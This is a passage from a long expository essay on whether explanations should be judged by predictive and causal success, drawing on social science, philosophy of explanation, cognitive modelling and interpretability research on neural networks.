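- whether the child's main carer had lost a job
- whether the carer had taken part in job training

The organisers scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for every family. The best scores were about 0.2 for material hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average, and with an R² of 0.05 it is only 2.5% smaller.

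Salganik and colleagues compared these results with a simple regression that used four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her education, whether she was married, and a measurement of the same outcome, or something close to it, from when the child was nine. The best of the 160 teams did only slightly better, though many used complex machine learning methods and had thousands more variables. In this case, opaque models had little advantage over one that anybody could read.

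Researchers had published more than 750 articles based on the same study. Salganik and colleagues concluded that social scientists need to reconcile the belief that this work has produced understanding with the fact that nobody could predict the outcomes accurately. A reader of the articles may well feel that they know why some children fall behind at school, but the Challenge shows that they probably could not predict which children will.

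The Challenge's results do not show that the published explanations are false. An article might claim that eviction lowers children's grades by a small amount on average, and this could be true even if grades remain very hard to predict, as with the second lottery ticket. The Challenge didn't test causal claims, since nobody in it intervened on anything. The teams could also use any method, so their scores don't test any particular theory. And some of the shortfall may be due to luck or to events after the age of nine, which no explanation based on earlier data could have covered.

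### Explanations written by AI

AI could make satisfying explanations much easier to produce. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), by the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett, considers proposals for scientists to use AI to survey the literature, stand in for human participants, analyse data and evaluate other scientists' work. Messeri and Crockett warn that scientists who rely on these tools may believe they understand more than they do, as in the illusion of explanatory depth. Scientists may also believe that they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tools, or that the tools reflect no point of view. The argument is conceptual, and Messeri and Crockett did not measure how often scientists make these mistakes.

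*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) argues that the evidence so far does not establish that large language models explain human decisions. Wang accepts that the models can predict what people choose and write plausible accounts of why, and that these accounts can suggest hypotheses worth testing. But Wang distinguishes both abilities from explanation, which requires evidence that an account matches what actually produced or shaped the choice.

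A system could predict a choice accurately from statistical patterns and then write a persuasive reason for it that had nothing to do with the prediction. Readers who saw an accurate prediction next to a sensible reason would naturally assume that the reason explained the choice. Wang suggests tests that could expose such a system, including swapping the outcomes. If a model gives a convincing reason for refusing a bet when told that someone refused it, and an equally convincing reason for accepting when told the opposite, then the quality of its reasons is no evidence that they are true. The students who read false endings to the Gurkha war were in a similar position.

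Wang's main example is research in which a language model predicts people's choices between gambles and gives reasons such as loss aversion. Suppose somebody has just received £10 and refuses a coin toss that would either win them another £15 or lose them the £10. This could be because losses hurt them more than gains please them, or because they dislike risk in general. Both reasons fit the choice, so Wang requires researchers to say which one they mean and to find a case where the two predict different choices.

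One such case offers the same person, before they receive anything, a choice between a certain £10 and a coin toss for £25 or nothing. The possible final amounts are the same as before, so someone who cares only about final amounts should again refuse the toss, but now no outcome counts as a loss. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, the person refuses the first toss, which is worth 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 20 = −2.5, and accepts the second, which is worth 12.5, more than the certain 10. A rationale that mentions loss aversion earns some credit as an explanation if it correctly predicts this reversal and the rival reason does not. Wang would still limit that credit to the kind of task and the population tested.

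Wang also considers the objection that this standard is unfair because people's accounts of their own decisions are often unreliable too. He cites experiments in which experimenters secretly switched the results of people's choices, and people then gave convincing reasons for choices they had not made. Wang replies that this is a reason to test both kinds of account. His paper is about standards of evidence and reports no new experiment, so it does not show how many of the rationales that language models write would pass. Whether a model's stated reasons match its own computation is a separate problem, which arises for explanations of neural networks in general.

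### Satisfying accounts as a guide to true ones

Scientists have to get their hypotheses from somewhere, and Watts accepts that explanations which make sense are a good place to look. His best-known model, developed with Steven Strogatz, describes networks in which most links are local but a few shortcuts connect everybody in a small number of steps. He got the idea of shortcuts when he moved from Australia to Cornell University and noticed that he now connected his old friends to his new ones. But he had to use mathematics to find out how few shortcuts a large network needs.

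Turco and Zuckerman give a stronger example, in which imagining people's reasons led to a successful new prediction. In a classic experiment, psychologists divide people into groups on a trivial basis, such as whether they prefer paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. People then favour members of their own group, which many psychologists took to be an automatic effect of belonging to a category. Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues considered the situation from a participant's point of view. The groups are almost the only thing everybody knows about, so it is reasonable to expect cooperation within them and to worry about one's reputation there. If so, the favouritism should disappear when people know their own group but their membership is not common knowledge, and the researchers found that it did.

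They also argue that neglecting people's reasons made Watts's own work less useful for prediction. In an online experiment called MusicLab, he and his colleagues let participants listen to unknown songs. When participants could see how often others had downloaded each song, the most popular songs became even more dominant, and different songs won in different groups. Turco and Zuckerman object that real fashions fade, whereas early leads in MusicLab only grew. They suggest this happened because participants were anonymous and had no reason to distinguish themselves from one another. Their suggestion is plausible and testable. If it is right, songs should lose their lead more easily when listeners can see one another's choices.

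A hypothetical example shows how both sides can be partly right. Suppose researchers have 100 candidate explanations, 20 of which are correct, and that 80% of the correct ones and 60% of the incorrect ones seem plausible. If they accept every plausible explanation, they accept 16 correct ones and 48 incorrect ones, so only a quarter are correct, which is slightly better than choosing at random. Now suppose they test the predictions of the plausible explanations, and 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the incorrect ones pass. About 14 correct and 5 incorrect explanations remain, so three-quarters are correct. By testing only the plausible explanations, the researchers run 36 fewer tests but miss four correct explanations.

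The benefit depends on correct explanations seeming plausible more often than incorrect ones. Turco and Zuckerman think this is generally the case. Watts suspects that, without rigorous testing, people who prefer satisfying explanations will tend to choose ones that fit the known cases too closely, since a storyteller can always add details that make an outcome seem inevitable. If 90% of the incorrect explanations in the example seemed plausible, only 18% of the plausible ones would be correct, and the researchers would do better to pick from all the explanations at random. Neither side has measured these proportions for sociology, and they may differ greatly between a study of friends' behaviour and a history of a financial crisis.

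## Why an explanation should answer for its causal and predictive success

Even if nobody knows how often satisfying explanations are correct, researchers can still test the ones they have. Watts and his colleagues argue that they should, because anyone who gives a causal explanation has already committed themselves to some predictions. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Scientific explanations usually make causal claims.
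2. Causal claims imply predictions, at least about what would happen if somebody intervened.
3. The plausibility of an explanation does not show that those predictions are correct.
4. People should therefore judge an explanation by testing its predictions.

Watts and colleagues defend the premise about predictions in their 2018 essay, concluding that it is fair to judge causal claims by the accuracy of their predictions, even if the researchers have no interest in forecasting. They also argue that predictive accuracy lets a field measure its progress. They recommend learning from the Common Task Framework in machine learning, in which researchers compete to predict the same outcomes, as the teams did in the Fragile Families Challenge. The other premises come from Watts's slides and his exchange with Turco and Zuckerman.

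### Examining the premises

Few people dispute that scientific explanations usually make causal claims. According to Watts, social scientists almost always mean causal explanation by "explanation". Researchers often make such claims even when their methods don't support them. Loftus cites an automated analysis of about 38,000 observational medical studies, which found direct causal language in about 32% of them. He also criticises researchers who avoid the word "cause" but hint at causation by writing that one thing "drives" another.

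A causal claim implies a prediction, even when it is about the past. Suppose the manager of a swimming pool says that attendance fell last July because she had raised the ticket price. If she is right, more people would have come at the old price, and a price cut should bring some of them back unless something else has changed. She can test this by setting the price at random from day to day. If the price makes no difference, that is evidence against her explanation, although a high price might still predict low attendance for other reasons. As Loftus points out, an experiment like this can refute a causal model without refuting a predictive model that uses the same variables.

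The prediction also depends on other assumptions. If attendance doesn't recover, the manager can blame wet weather or a new rival. Random pricing controls for the weather, because over enough days it rains about equally often on cheap days and expensive ones. But it can't rule out that the swimmers have changed since last July. A failed prediction shows that the explanation or one of the other assumptions is wrong, but not which.

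Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight suggest that the premise about plausibility is true if "plausible" means easy to believe. But scientists also call an explanation plausible when it fits theories that have passed many tests, and that fit is evidence that the explanation is correct. Suppose 90% of correct explanations and 10% of incorrect ones pass a certain test. An explanation that had an even chance of being correct before the test has a 90% chance after passing it. An explanation that would overturn much of chemistry, and had one chance in a thousand before the test, still has less than a 1% chance after passing it. It would be a mistake to judge an explanation only by the latest test, though people trust chemistry because of earlier tests.

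The conclusion makes success necessary for a good causal explanation, but success may not be sufficient. In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (2021), the neuroscientist Jessica Thompson quotes an old remark that the best material model of a cat is another cat, or preferably the same one. A second cat would respond to food, dogs and medicine much as the first does, so its owner could use it to predict the effects of many interventions, but having it would not explain the first cat's behaviour.

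### Hempel and Oppenheim's view

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that explanation and prediction share the same logical form. On their account, an explanation of an event is a valid argument whose conclusion is that the event occurred. Its premises must be true and must include at least one general law, along with the particular conditions at the time. For example, water expands when it freezes, a car's radiator was full of water and tightly sealed, and the temperature fell far below zero, so the radiator cracked.

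Hempel and Oppenheim held that an explanation is not fully adequate unless people could have used it to predict the event, had they known its premises in time. If the owner finds the cracked radiator in the morning and then works out the premises, her argument explains the crack. She could have used the same argument to predict the crack if she had known the premises the evening before. Watts cites Hempel and Oppenheim for the claim that causality implies predictions.

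Explanation and prediction differ in form, because a good prediction from laws can fail to explain what it predicts. The best-known example is a flagpole. When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a shadow 17.3 metres long. We can derive the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the law that light travels in straight lines, and this explains the shadow. We can derive the height from the shadow and the angle just as validly, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is 10 metres tall.

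The barometer is another counterexample. A sharp fall in its reading is a good sign that a storm is coming, but the reading doesn't explain the storm, since a drop in air pressure causes both. Like the flagpole's shadow, the number of cars in the pool's car park is a consequence of what it predicts, in this case attendance. These cases show that a successful prediction need not explain anything. Watts argues that an explanation must make predictions, and the cases don't contradict that. By 1965 Hempel himself was defending only the claim that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and he left the converse open.

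### Woodward and what would have happened otherwise

The philosopher James Woodward's account of explanation in *Making Things Happen* (2003) handles both counterexamples. He holds that an explanation should let people answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. It must describe how the outcome depends on its causes, and this dependence must hold under interventions. X helps to explain Y only if Y would change under some intervention on X that affects Y only through X. The relationship has to hold under some range of interventions, but it need not be a universal law, and it explains more if the range is wider.

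Sawing the 10-metre flagpole in half shortens its shadow to 8.7 metres, but shortening the shadow by shining a floodlight on its far end doesn't change the pole's height. The pole's height therefore explains the shadow's length, and not the other way round. Likewise, pushing a barometer's needle down by hand doesn't cause a storm, but a large drop in air pressure might. Woodward does not require that people have a practical way to cause such a drop.

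Woodward's account keeps explanation connected to prediction, because the answer to a what-if question predicts what people would observe if somebody made a certain change. The counterexamples no longer work because they rely on predictions from passive observation, which can succeed even when they run in the wrong causal direction. When no experiment is possible, methods such as invariant prediction can sometimes provide a test. Woodward's account therefore gives a reason to ask that explanations succeed causally and not only as forecasts. Its drawback is that some what-if questions are about past events, which nobody can change.

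### Single past events and evolution

The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in 1959 that people can often explain what they could not have predicted. One of his examples was paresis, a brain disease caused by untreated syphilis. Nobody gets paresis without having had syphilis, but most people with untreated syphilis never get paresis. If a patient has paresis, his syphilis explains it. But a doctor who had known only about the syphilis should have predicted that he would not get paresis.

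This is a good objection to Hempel and Oppenheim, but it doesn't refute the claim that causal explanations imply predictions. Suppose 20% of people with untreated syphilis develop paresis. Predicting "no paresis" for each of them is right 80% of the time, so the explanation never changes the forecast for an individual. But the explanation still implies that curing 1,000 infected people early will prevent about 200 cases, which doctors can check.

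Scriven was mainly interested in evolution. Suppose an island has two species of mouse, and only the one that swims well survives a flood. Biologists can explain this afterwards, although nobody could have predicted the flood. Their explanation still has implications for cases they haven't examined. For example, good swimmers should have survived more often on other islands that flooded. In his reply to Turco and Zuckerman, Watts uses "prediction" in this broad sense. He suggests that researchers build a model from some cases, then test its prediction for a similar case they left out. That case may have happened centuries ago. The prediction may be a probability or a general pattern, such as how the range of outcomes changes when people influence one another.

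Comparisons like these test an explanation of a kind of event, but may do little to explain a particular one. Watts imagines an analysis of every band on record that accounts for 30–40% of the variation in success, and in which having one star member helps most. The Beatles had no such star, so the analysis would leave their success unexplained. He concludes that many questions about why something happened have no direct answer.

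His slides cite a related distinction between the effects of causes and the causes of effects. Suppose the pool manager's experiment shows that 40% of local families come in a given week when the price is low and 30% when it is high. She then knows the average effect of the price, but she may also want to know how many of the 70% who stay away at the high price do so because of it. The families who would come only at the low price could be as few as 10% of all families or as many as 40%, so the price could be the reason for anything from one-seventh to four-sevenths of the absences. Including more families in the experiment would not narrow this range. An explanation of why a particular family stayed away may be correct, but the manager should be less confident in it than in her claim about the average effect.

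### Explanations that are not causal

Some explanations don't seem to mention causes. In the eighteenth century, Königsberg had seven bridges connecting four areas of land, and nobody could find a walk that crossed each bridge exactly once. The mathematician Leonhard Euler explained why. Whenever a walker passes through an area, she uses one bridge to arrive and another to leave. So for such a walk to exist, every area must have an even number of bridges, except possibly the areas where the walk starts and ends. In Königsberg all four areas had an odd number, so the walk was impossible.

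This explanation has many observable consequences, even though it doesn't describe anything that stopped the walkers. It implies that every future attempt will fail with the current bridges, and that adding a bridge between any two of the areas will make the walk possible, because only two areas will then have an odd number of bridges. Woodward suggested that causal and non-causal explanations may have in common that they answer what-if questions.

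In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues mention two other views on which explanations need not give causal details. On one, an explanation can describe constraints on a system, as Euler did. On the other, it can show that the system belongs to a large class of systems that behave alike despite different details. This second kind of explanation implies that changing those details will make no difference, which researchers can also test. Explanations within pure mathematics are a real exception, because an explanation of why a theorem is true predicts nothing about experiments, and mathematicians judge it by other standards. Watts and his colleagues can accept this exception because they are concerned with explanations of what happens in the world.

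### Outcomes that depend partly on chance

Even an excellent explanation will predict badly if much of the outcome is due to luck. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out that being right 55% of the time is strikingly good for predicting whether a share price will rise, based on its past returns, but extremely poor for predicting the movement of the Earth. They therefore measure how much of the predictable variation a theory captures, which they call its completeness:

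completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the theory) / (error of the naive rule − lowest achievable error)

The naive rule might guess at random or always guess the average. The lowest achievable error is that of the best possible rule using the same information as the theory. If the errors are 1.0 for the naive rule, 0.6 for the theory and 0.5 for the best rule, completeness is (1.0 − 0.6)/(1.0 − 0.5), or 80%. The theory removes only 40% of the naive rule's error, but even the best rule removes only 50%.

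To estimate the lowest achievable error, Fudenberg and colleagues make a table with the best prediction for each combination of facts, based on past cases with exactly that combination. They then test the table on other cases. In one application, people try to produce a random-looking series of coin tosses, and the task is to predict the next toss from the previous seven. There are only 128 combinations, so the researchers can observe each one many times. The method would not work for the Fragile Families data, where thousands of variables make practically every family unique. This is one reason nobody knows how much of the error in that competition was avoidable.

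The best model tested on the imitated coin tosses was only 24% complete, so it probably misses regularities in people's behaviour. Cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people value gambles, was 95% complete, although its mean squared error of 67.38 might have looked bad on its own. Researchers would need new information about the people or the gambles to improve on it much. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that economic models are nearly complete in several other settings, including the average rate of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but fall far short of machine learning elsewhere.

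Completeness depends on the information and the cases researchers choose, and it does not measure whether a theory has the causes right. At the pool, always guessing the average gives an error of 2, and the best rule based on temperature and the number of cars gives an error of 0.2. The rule that uses only the cars has an error of 0.25, so it is 97% complete. The causal rule, which uses only temperature, has an error of 1, so it is 56% complete. If the manager had never counted the cars, the causal rule would be 100% complete, because no better rule would be available.

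The ranking of the two rules reverses when someone sets the number of cars at random. The cars then carry no information about attendance, so the lowest achievable error rises to 1. The causal rule achieves this error and is 100% complete, while the rule that uses the cars has an error of 4.25 and a completeness of −225%. Completeness can therefore account for chance in a test of a causal explanation, but only if researchers measure it under the interventions the explanation is about.

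A flexible theory might also score well because it could have fitted almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with a measure of restrictiveness. *Theory as data compression* (2026) explains that researchers measure restrictiveness by generating artificial datasets within certain limits and seeing how closely the theory can fit them. If it can fit nearly all of them, its fit to the real data is weak evidence about why people behave as they do.

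### The dispute in psychology

Rocca and Yarkoni (2021), in *Putting Psychology to the Test*, argue that psychologists should judge models on shared benchmarks, by how well they predict new data. To show why, they reanalysed results from the Many Labs Project, which had retested 13 classic psychological effects with large samples. In one experiment, participants estimated the height of Mount Everest after seeing an unrealistically high or low figure. The figure they saw accounted for 57% of the variance in their estimates, and the model predicted new participants' estimates just as well.

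Another experiment tested the sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because one has already paid for it. Participants said how likely they would be to go to a football game on a freezing day with a ticket they had either paid for or got for free. The effect replicated, with an overall p-value below 0.001. But a model that predicted participants' answers from the version they had read had an R² of only 0.02 on the data used to fit it and −0.02 on new participants, which is slightly worse than guessing the average answer. When Rocca and Yarkoni fitted a separate model for each of the 36 sites, 15 sites had a statistically significant effect, and at 14 of those the model was worse than guessing the average for new participants.

 

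Rocca and Yarkoni think it far from obvious that this replication should count as support for a theory. Whether it should depends on what the theory claims. If it claims that paying for a ticket makes people slightly more willing to go on average, then it correctly predicted the average. If it claims that sunk costs have a large influence on what individuals decide, then the result counts heavily against it. Psychologists who report only that an effect exists don't specify which claim they are making.

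Other psychologists worry about the opposite mistake, replacing explanation with prediction. Knauff, Butz and colleagues (2026) call this a threat to psychological science in *When prediction replaces explanation*. Much of the recent argument has been about Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues trained further on over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Helmholtz Munich's *AI That Thinks Like Us* presents the model as a new way to improve psychological theories. *Centaur: A model without a theory* accepts that it predicted people's responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments, but denies that successful prediction implies successful explanation.

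In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) object that Centaur proposes no mechanisms of thought. They argue that such a model could also fit behaviour that no human shows, such as memories that become easier to recall over time. Established theories of the mind rule out such behaviour. The complaint is that the model is not restrictive enough, and Watts could agree with it.

Some of the other criticisms call for harder tests of prediction. The critique with the subtitle *A model without a theory* reports that Centaur behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* finds that much of its advantage comes from the way people's choices depend on their earlier choices. If somebody has pressed the left button five times in a row, a model may be able to guess the next press without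 using any information about the task. But the critics also doubt that psychologists would learn much even from a model that passed every such test. As with the second cat, better predictions can't answer that objection.

In *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, Del Giudice warns against using models built for prediction to explain things without considering the trade-offs. Researchers often bias such models deliberately to stop them from fitting noise. Shrinking every estimated effect towards zero, for example, can improve predictions but makes the estimates misleading as measures of causes. Psychologists may not always have to choose between prediction and explanation, however. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), a system called GeCCo uses a language model to write interpretable cognitive models as code, and these matched or exceeded both Centaur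 and the best models written by people.

### Networks that predict the brain

Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about vision. They train neural networks to recognise objects in images, then use the networks' internal activity to predict activity in the ventral visual stream, a series of brain areas involved in recognising objects. Colaço and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, in which a network predicted neurons' responses to new images much better than traditional models did.

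Critics say that modeling the brain with a neural network replaces one black box with another. Thompson answers that they need to explain why predictive accuracy was acceptable evidence for hand-built models but is not for neural networks. One possible reason is that researchers build a traditional model of hearing around a hypothesis, such as that certain neurons respond to combinations of pitch and timing, so the model's success supports that hypothesis. If a network trained on natural sounds predicts the same neurons better, nobody knows at first which hypothesis its success supports.

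Colaço and colleagues recommend that researchers say which phenomenon they want to explain and which features of the network they attribute to the brain. Nobody claims that a layer has as many units as the matching brain area has neurons, so a difference in those numbers is no objection. But some researchers claim that successive layers correspond to successive brain areas. Sexton and Love tested this in 2022 by translating recorded brain activity into activity in a network's layers. Even activity from early visual areas reproduced the network's performance only when they mapped it to a high layer, which counts against that claim.

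Some critics also object that people barely understand the networks, but Colaço and colleagues note that philosophers disagree about whether that matters for explanation. In *The scientific value of explanation and prediction*, Lin (2023) expects criticism of the networks to prompt new work that reconciles explanatory and predictive models. Researchers could further test a proposed correspondence between a network and the brain by silencing a brain area and the matching part of the network, then checking whether both make the same mistakes.

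## Testing explanations of neural networks by prediction and intervention

An explanation of a neural network is itself a model of that network. It can be used to predict what the network will output for a given input, such as an x-ray image, and to identify what inside the network leads to that output. Like any other model, it can be easy to read and false. Before anyone noticed that the x-ray network relied on the laboratory's markers, people could have explained its accuracy by saying that it had learned to recognise signs of disease. An explanation can also be accurate but hard to read, as a full list of the network's parameters and operations would be. The list determines the network's output for every input and after every internal change, but a person would learn little from reading it.

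In a predictive test, researchers check whether such an explanation correctly predicts the network's behaviour on inputs they didn't use to find it. In a causal test, they change the internal part that the explanation names and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. The causal test applies Woodward's standard to the inside of a network.

Neural networks are convenient for testing explanations by prediction and intervention. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that researchers know every parameter of a network, can repeat any experiment exactly, and can change any internal value as precisely as they like. Yet they usually don't know how the network performs its task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily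 faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's. An explanation of a network that adds three numbers, for example, can be behaviourally faithful without being explanatorily faithful.

### Causal abstraction in a small network

Suppose a network takes three numbers, x, y and z, and outputs their sum. Somebody explains that it adds x and y first, stores the result, and then adds z. This explanation is an algorithm with one intermediate quantity, S = x + y, and the output S + z. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing S in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change inside the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, give the formal definitions. The usual test swaps values between two runs of the network:

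1. Say where S is supposed to be, for example in a unit called a, between the input and the output.
2. Run the network on a base input, say (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
3. Run it on another input, say (4, 5, 6), and record the value of a.
4. Run the base input again, but replace a with the recorded value and let the rest of the network continue as usual.
5. Make the same swap in the algorithm. S becomes 4 + 5 = 9 and z is still 3, so the output should be 12.
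6. Compare the two outputs, and repeat the procedure for many pairs of inputs. The share of swaps in which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The table applies this test to three networks, each with two internal units.

| Network | Unit a | Unit b | Output | Output after swapping a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x + y | z | a + b | 12 |
| B | x | y + z | a + b | 9 |
| C | x + y + 3z | x + y − z | (a + b)/2 | 13.5 |

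All three networks add correctly, so the explanation will look equally good for each if researchers compare only the outputs on ordinary inputs. The swap shows that the explanation is true of network A when a is the proposed location. The explanation is false for network B, which adds y and z first, although it predicts B's output for every input.

Network C fails only because the test was applied to individual units. Neither unit holds x + y, but the combination (a + 3b)/4 does, and (a − b)/4 holds z. For the base input, both combinations equal 3. If we replace the first with 9, keep the second and convert back into units, we get a = 18 and b = 6, and the output is 12, as the algorithm predicts.

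Sutter and colleagues call this kind of reversible translation an alignment map. Researchers need such maps because networks often spread a quantity over many units. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a method called distributed alignment search, in which a computer adjusts the map until the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts. The map is normally linear, meaning it uses only weighted sums of the units, as the map for network C does. This limit reflects a common hypothesis that networks encode information linearly.

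A good score doesn't show that the algorithm is the only one that fits. Suppose network D has three units that copy x, y and z, and its last step adds all three at once, so it never computes x + y. We can still map its units to x + y, x − y and z, which are 3, −1 and 3 for the base input. If we replace the first value with 9 and convert back, the units become 4, 5 and 3, and the output is again 12. Network D passes every such test because the map does the addition that we attribute to the network. With a different map, it would also pass as a network that adds y and z first.

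### Matching almost any network to any algorithm

If a linear map can add two numbers, a more flexible map can do much more. Sutter and colleagues prove that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, given four further conditions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as texts can.
- Every layer of the network keeps all the information about the input.
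- In every layer, some set of values leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.

The theorem applies to the swaps described above, where the new values come from running the network on other inputs. Sutter and colleagues argue that its conditions hold at least approximately for many real networks.

To see why the theorem is plausible, suppose x, y and z are digits. Network E assigns each of the 1,000 possible inputs its own arbitrary code, and its last step looks up the answer for that code. Although nothing inside the network resembles x + y, a map can use a long table to turn the code for (1, 2, 3) into "x + y is 3 and z is 3". After the swap, the map has to turn "x + y is 9 and z is 3" back into a code. It can choose any code for which the last step gives 12, so the swap works perfectly. A different table would make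 the network match an algorithm that first calculates x − y and later corrects for it.

The theorem only proves that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether a computer could find one. They first trained small networks that received two pairs of items and had to answer yes if the items were equal in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. The trained networks were right more than 99% of the time. With linear maps, algorithms that compute these equalities matched the early layers well and the third layer much less well, so a researcher might conclude that the intermediate answers were in the early layers. With flexible non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where those answers were. The most flexible maps scored over 80% even on untrained networks with random parameters.

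Some matches were harder to find. An algorithm that copies the first item before doing the rest of the task scored about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that even their non-linear maps weren't flexible enough to match it.

They also tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on a task that requires choosing the right name to complete a short text. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, the correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear, then uses that order to choose a name. Only the two larger models learned the task. But with non-linear maps, the algorithm perfectly matched models of every size with random parameters. It also matched, less accurately, the smaller trained models, which can't do the task. These results go further than the theorem,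 which assumes that the network gets the answers right.

An explanation can therefore pass a causal test even though the network does nothing like what the explanation describes. In these experiments, a predictive test revealed the problem. The maps worked on new swaps involving names used to fit them, but when Sutter and colleagues tested a map on other names, its accuracy was low. As with the car park rule, success on held-out cases of the same kind did not guarantee success under new conditions.

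The other remedy is to limit the complexity of the map. If a map is too simple to perform the algorithm's steps itself, a good match is better evidence that the network performs them. How well a limit works depends on the algorithm. Allowing only linear maps helps in the equality task, because no linear map can decide whether two items are equal, but it doesn't help with network D, because addition is linear. In the experiment with names, the linear map's score rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance, as one would hope. But the score was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even this map may have learned part of the task.

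A strict limit on a map's complexity can also reject true explanations, since there is evidence that networks encode some quantities non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. They recommend a linear map if there is reason to think the network encodes the relevant quantities linearly, and otherwise a trade-off chosen case by case.

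The map also affects how interpretable an explanation is. "It adds x and y first" is short, but for network E it is correct only with a table of about a thousand rows. The table is hard to read, but it has to be counted as part of the explanation, because without it nobody could say which internal change corresponds to a change in x + y.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Much simpler methods can also produce plausible explanations of random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found spots in its brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. They had tested many spots without correcting for coincidences. If researchers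 test 500 unrelated quantities, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they should expect about 25 false discoveries.

Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with BERT, a language model, after replacing its parameters with random numbers. They gave it 300 sentences from a collection of film reviews and recorded its internal values. Several combinations of these values correlated significantly with whether the reviews were positive or negative. A probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal values, also predicted whether the reviews were positive or negative better than chance.

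The random network had learned nothing about films or opinions. But the words of a review still affect its internal values, so a probe can learn which patterns tend to accompany words like "dreadful". The probe has done the learning, much as the alignment map did the addition in network D. A probe's success therefore shows that the network's internal values contain the information, but doesn't show that the network uses it.

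The same paper collects similar failures of other methods. Some methods highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's decision, and the highlighted images can still look sensible after researchers randomise the network's parameters. Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal values into components that are mostly inactive, have found apparently meaningful components in language models with random parameters. People can find an explanation convincing when there is nothing for it to explain, as the students did when they explained false endings to a war.

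One check is to apply the same method to a copy of the network with random parameters. If a probe detects the sentiment of a review 80% of the time in a trained network and 72% of the time in the random copy, at most the extra 8 percentage points are evidence of what training added. Méloux and colleagues report that a formal version of this check removed some false discoveries from probes and made other effects much smaller, but they still consider it a very easy test to pass.

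Their deeper worry is that the evidence often fits many incompatible explanations. Correcting for coincidences solved the salmon's problem, but no such correction can tell us whether network D adds x and y first or y and z first. Causal tests are also difficult because networks often contain several parts that can do the same job. Researchers may disable a part that seemed important and find that the behaviour doesn't change, because another part has compensated. This result would not show that the disabled part had no role beforehand.

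### Predicting the rule that a network will follow

The studies so far suggest that a good causal test needs to be supplemented by prediction. An explanation can also predict well and fail the causal test. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules gave the same answers on the training data. One accepts a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The other also requires the brackets to be properly nested, so that no closing bracket comes before its partner. The rules give different answers for strings like "())(", which has two brackets of each kind but closes one that was never opened. The training data contained no such strings.

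All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar kinds of strings. On unfamiliar kinds, some followed the counting rule, some came close to the nesting rule, and many of the deeper models fell in between. Another 18 models followed neither rule and accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. This shortcut would often have been wrong on familiar strings, so the models can't have relied on it there, and nobody could have discovered it from their answers to those strings.

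Li and colleagues tried to predict a model's behaviour on the unfamiliar strings by looking inside it while it processed familiar ones. They examined its attention heads, which combine information from different positions in the text, weighting some more than others. In some heads, the weights differed between positions where there had been more closing than opening brackets and all other positions. A model needs this information to apply the nesting rule, so the researchers predicted that any model with at least one such head would follow that rule.

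Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly rejected the badly nested strings. The prediction missed some models, since only 68% of those that mostly rejected the strings had one. The heads also helped to predict the behaviour of new types of model. Li and colleagues held back all the models with a particular number of layers and training setting, then measured how often a method ranked a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen other model. A method using the heads did so 73% of the time. A method using only design choices, such as the number of layers, did so 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. When the new models had familiar designs, however, the design choices alone predicted better than the heads, at 95% compared with 85%.

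The researchers then tested causation by forcing the heads to weight all earlier positions equally. Some heads had consistently given more weight to positions where the closing brackets so far outnumbered the opening ones, and models with these heads followed the nesting rule less after the change. Another type of head had favored different positions depending on how the string ended. Models whose heads behaved this way on the unfamiliar strings followed the nesting rule more after the change. Having this second type of head was therefore a good sign that a model would reject badly nested strings, even though the heads made it accept more of them.

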